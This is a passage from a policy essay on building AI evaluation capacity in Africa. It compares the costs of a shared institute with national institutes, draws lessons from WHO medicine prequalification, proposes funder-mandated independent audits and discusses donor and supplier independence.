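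The nearest UN equivalent focuses on training people. In July 2026, AI centres from four continents launched the AI Capacity Development Network in Geneva with UN support. JKUAT, a Kenyan university and founding member, lists shared computing, datasets and professional courses among the network's activities, but not model testing. The network relies on in-kind contributions. Its members could still agree to set aside some of the shared computing for evaluators.

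### What one shared institute would save

Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of an AI safety institute at $10 million. They give no source, and they count eleven members in the Network, while official statements list ten. Budgets also vary widely. Britain, for example, gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. The $10 million figure is adequate for rough comparisons but too unreliable to use in setting a budget.

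If all 55 members of the African Union set up institutes of that size, they would spend $550 million a year. One shared institute with three times the average budget would cost $30 million, or about $0.55 million per member. The third row adds a small, invented sum for a modest office in each country.

| Arrangement | Total per year | Average per member |
|---|---|---|
| 55 national institutes at $10 million | $550 million | $10 million |
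| One shared institute at $30 million | $30 million | $0.55 million |
| The shared institute and a $1 million office in every country | $85 million | $1.55 million |

The local offices nearly triple the cost of sharing, but the total of $85 million is still about 85% less than the cost of 55 separate institutes. Roughly two-thirds of the money would go to the local offices, which would find the urgent problems, write questions in local languages and make sure that someone used the results. A plan that pays only for the central laboratory would leave most of this work undone.

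The comparison also overstates the savings from sharing, because nobody expects all 55 African countries to build their own institutes. If only ten did, the total cost would be $100 million. A shared institute would then save $70 million, though it would also serve the 45 countries that would otherwise have none.

A shared institute would also have a queue. If it could examine 40 systems a year, the average member would have fewer than one examined, while its ministries might be running dozens. The institute would therefore be most useful for testing models that many countries use, while local teams audited the systems built on them. Members would argue about which languages to test first, and the largest contributors would probably expect priority.

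A country can learn to run tests before it has a $30 million institute, because some useful work costs much less. Adan and colleagues describe a study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, that tested how much recorded speech a model needs to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The study used about 20 hours of high-end chip time.

### What medicines regulation suggests

Poor countries have faced this problem before with imported medicines. Few could inspect every foreign factory or check every manufacturer's data. In 2001 the World Health Organization (WHO) began to prequalify medicines, at first mainly for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Its assessors study the manufacturer's evidence and inspect the factory, and the WHO publishes a list of products that pass. UN agencies and other buyers can choose from the list.

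Prequalification gained much of its influence from the funders who paid for the medicines. The Global Fund, which finances treatment for the same three diseases, normally required HIV drugs to have either WHO prequalification or approval from a strict national regulator. Manufacturers therefore had a large market to gain by passing. In a 2010 study of more than 17,000 donor-funded purchases of HIV drugs, Brenda Waning and colleagues found that Indian makers of generics had come to supply over 80% of that market in poorer countries. Prequalification helped buyers trust cheap medicines from factories they had never seen, though lower prices, Indian patent law and a separate American approval scheme also contributed to the Indian companies' success.

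Under a WHO procedure that began in the early 2010s, national regulators can receive WHO's full assessment of a medicine in confidence, with the manufacturer's consent, and aim to decide within 90 days whether to allow it. This is a careful form of regulatory reliance, because the local regulator sees the evidence and can still refuse the medicine. Regulators in East Africa went further and assessed some medicines together. People who worked on that programme reported that registration time fell from about two years to around one.

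The African Medicines Agency shows how slowly a continental body can develop. African Union leaders adopted its treaty in February 2019, and it came into force in November 2021 after fifteen countries had ratified it. The agency didn't get its first director-general until 2025. Frontier AI models changed greatly in those six years. By contrast, regulators from Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines jointly in 2013 without waiting for a treaty, and each kept the right to make its own decisions. A few African governments could start to test AI in the same way.

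Reliance also has gaps. In 2022 about 70 children in the Gambia died of kidney injury, and investigators linked the deaths to contaminated cough syrups imported from India. The syrups were not prequalified, and the Gambia had no laboratory that could test them. A shared list protects people only from faults in the products it covers, so someone still has to check what is imported.

A shared list is harder to keep for AI than for medicines. An approved tablet should contain the same ingredients next year, and its maker has to report important changes, but a supplier can replace a hosted AI model overnight. Suppose testers need three months to evaluate a model in ten languages, and the supplier replaces it every four months. Their results would describe the current version for only one month in four. If they could repeat the most important tests in two weeks, those results would be current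 for about three and a half months in four. A local copy of an open-weight model is more like a tablet, since it stays the same until its owner changes it.

Chemists also have an agreed way to compare a generic medicine with the established product it must match, but evaluators have no equivalent reference for good medical advice in Krio. Medicines can behave differently in a hot climate or in patients with other illnesses, but a chatbot's performance depends far more on local conditions, including its instructions, the documents it searches and how people phrase their questions.

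A shared assessment would have to state exactly what the testers examined. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru warn in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) that readers could misunderstand Kenya's tests of AI agents. Someone who hears that a national institute has tested AI in Swahili may conclude that AI is now safe to use in Swahili, although those tests didn't cover the harmful content and jailbreaks the three researchers studied. Just as a medicine's approval names the illness and dose, an AI approval could name the model version, languages, uses and attacks tested, along with its expiry date.

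### Making funders require audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose a faster route that needs no new institute. They want development banks, aid agencies and foundations to pay for an AI system only if someone independent evaluates it. The project's budget would cover the evaluation, which would continue after launch. The contract, signed before anyone knew the results, would require their publication. Funders would also pay for tests that work with any supplier's model.

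Requiring independent evaluation as a condition of funding could reach many AI systems quickly because the money is concentrated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in international development totals $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. Two percent of that total, or $7 million to $12 million, would pay for 140 to 240 audits a year at an assumed $50,000 each. Fewer than twenty audits were published in the past decade. They know of no major funder that has made independent evaluation a binding condition, and the World Bank's environmental and social rules for its lending don't mention AI.

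Medical research offers some support for the idea. Clinical trial registrations tripled within two years after leading journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also cite a study of large heart-disease trials in which the share with positive results fell from 57% to 8% after registration became standard. The study covered only 55 trials, and treatments changed over the same period, so registration may explain only part of the fall. The growth in registrations is better evidence for their argument, because it shows how fast people can change their behaviour when someone who controls something they want makes the change a condition of getting it.

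The arrangement for HIV drugs is probably the closest parallel. The WHO did the technical work, the Global Fund made that work commercially important, and national regulators kept the final decision. Funders of AI could give a shared institute the same kind of influence by accepting its evaluations as proof that a project had met their conditions. Payments from these funders would also give the institute a steadier income.

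Audits required by funders would still miss much of the AI in use, such as free chatbots that people sign up for themselves and software that a tax authority buys from its own budget. Governments could require the same audits in procurement contracts, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest, but a ministry that wants a quick launch has less reason to do so than an outside funder. These audits also wouldn't show whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

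Funders have interests too, and one that has praised a project in its annual report may not welcome a critical audit. A funder prompted the audit of the Latin American child-welfare model, yet the report has never been published. The publication clause therefore matters more than the promise to hold an audit. It could allow narrow exceptions, such as patients' records or instructions that would help an attacker.

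### Donors, suppliers and independence

A shared African institute would probably depend on foreign donors at first. Canada and Britain support the Cape Town hub, and most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council's *Kenya AI* (2026). The African Union has long relied on outside partners for much of its programme spending. Donors can change priorities after an election, and a laboratory may lose its engineers within months if their salaries stop.

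Donor money doesn't always reduce independence, though. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, and only two gave the African team a high degree of independence. One was Sunbird's, which had a grant from an American foundation. The other was a South African study of sentiment in social media posts, which used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Both teams controlled their own methods and publication, and were limited mainly by money and volunteers' time. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so teams with secure resources were bound to score well, but the cases still show that evaluators can accept a grant and keep control of the important decisions.

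Free computing from AI suppliers is a less reliable basis for evaluation. A team of African researchers translated two English tests into six African languages and used them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The team published its results, and nothing suggests that OpenAI influenced them. But a supplier can let credits run out, and researchers who need more may avoid the tests most likely to displease the supplier. None of the programmes these projects used renewed long-term access automatically, and none of the commercial ones published its rules on what researchers could report.

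The same concern applies to the $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. It will pay for health, education and other programmes in poorer countries, partly through credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard see real benefits in it, but warn that many services could come to depend on one company for both the model and the tests. The partners could reduce this risk by paying an outside body to evaluate the services with tests that also work on competing models.

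A shared institute could protect its independence by capping the share of its budget from any one donor and refusing money from companies whose models it tests. It would still need those companies' cooperation, because only the supplier of a hosted model can provide a version without safeguards. If a supplier refused, the institute could publish the refusal, and its members could favour competitors when buying AI.

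### Too many centres, and reports that nobody has to use

Africa may soon have more AI councils than evaluators. Besides the bodies in the table, the African Union has an advisory group, and Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* describes another new council that will advise governments on AI. Each body needs a secretariat and meetings, and they will compete for the same few donors.

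These plans already draw on the same few people. Wiaterek and Abungu co-authored both the proposal for an African AI Safety Institute and the plan for a task force. Rachel Adams, who also co-authored the institute proposal, leads the organisation that launched the Cape Town hub with the university. This overlap makes the plans easier to merge or coordinate, but it also means that the proposals are not independent evidence that African governments, rather than the researchers who study the subject, want such an institute.

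Some duplication is useful, because two laboratories can catch each other's mistakes, but paying three organisations to run the same English test on the same model is wasteful. The centres could divide the work by language and subject. Nairobi, for instance, could be responsible for Swahili and fraud, and Cape Town for southern African languages. They would need compatible formats, and the Network's guidance could help even countries that aren't members with this.

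The last step in the table, acting on results, would remain the weakest in all these plans. None of the five African bodies would have the power to make a ministry correct a system. The ministry could also refuse to let evaluators in, as happened to Amnesty International in India. A treaty could create such powers, but the medicines agency's history suggests this would take years.

National governments could make more use of ordinary rules. A health ministry's contracts, for example, could allow the shared institute to test the service, require the supplier to answer a serious finding within 30 days, and commit the ministry to publishing its decision within 90 days. The ministry could still keep a flawed service running if the alternative were no service, but it would have to explain that choice to the service's users.
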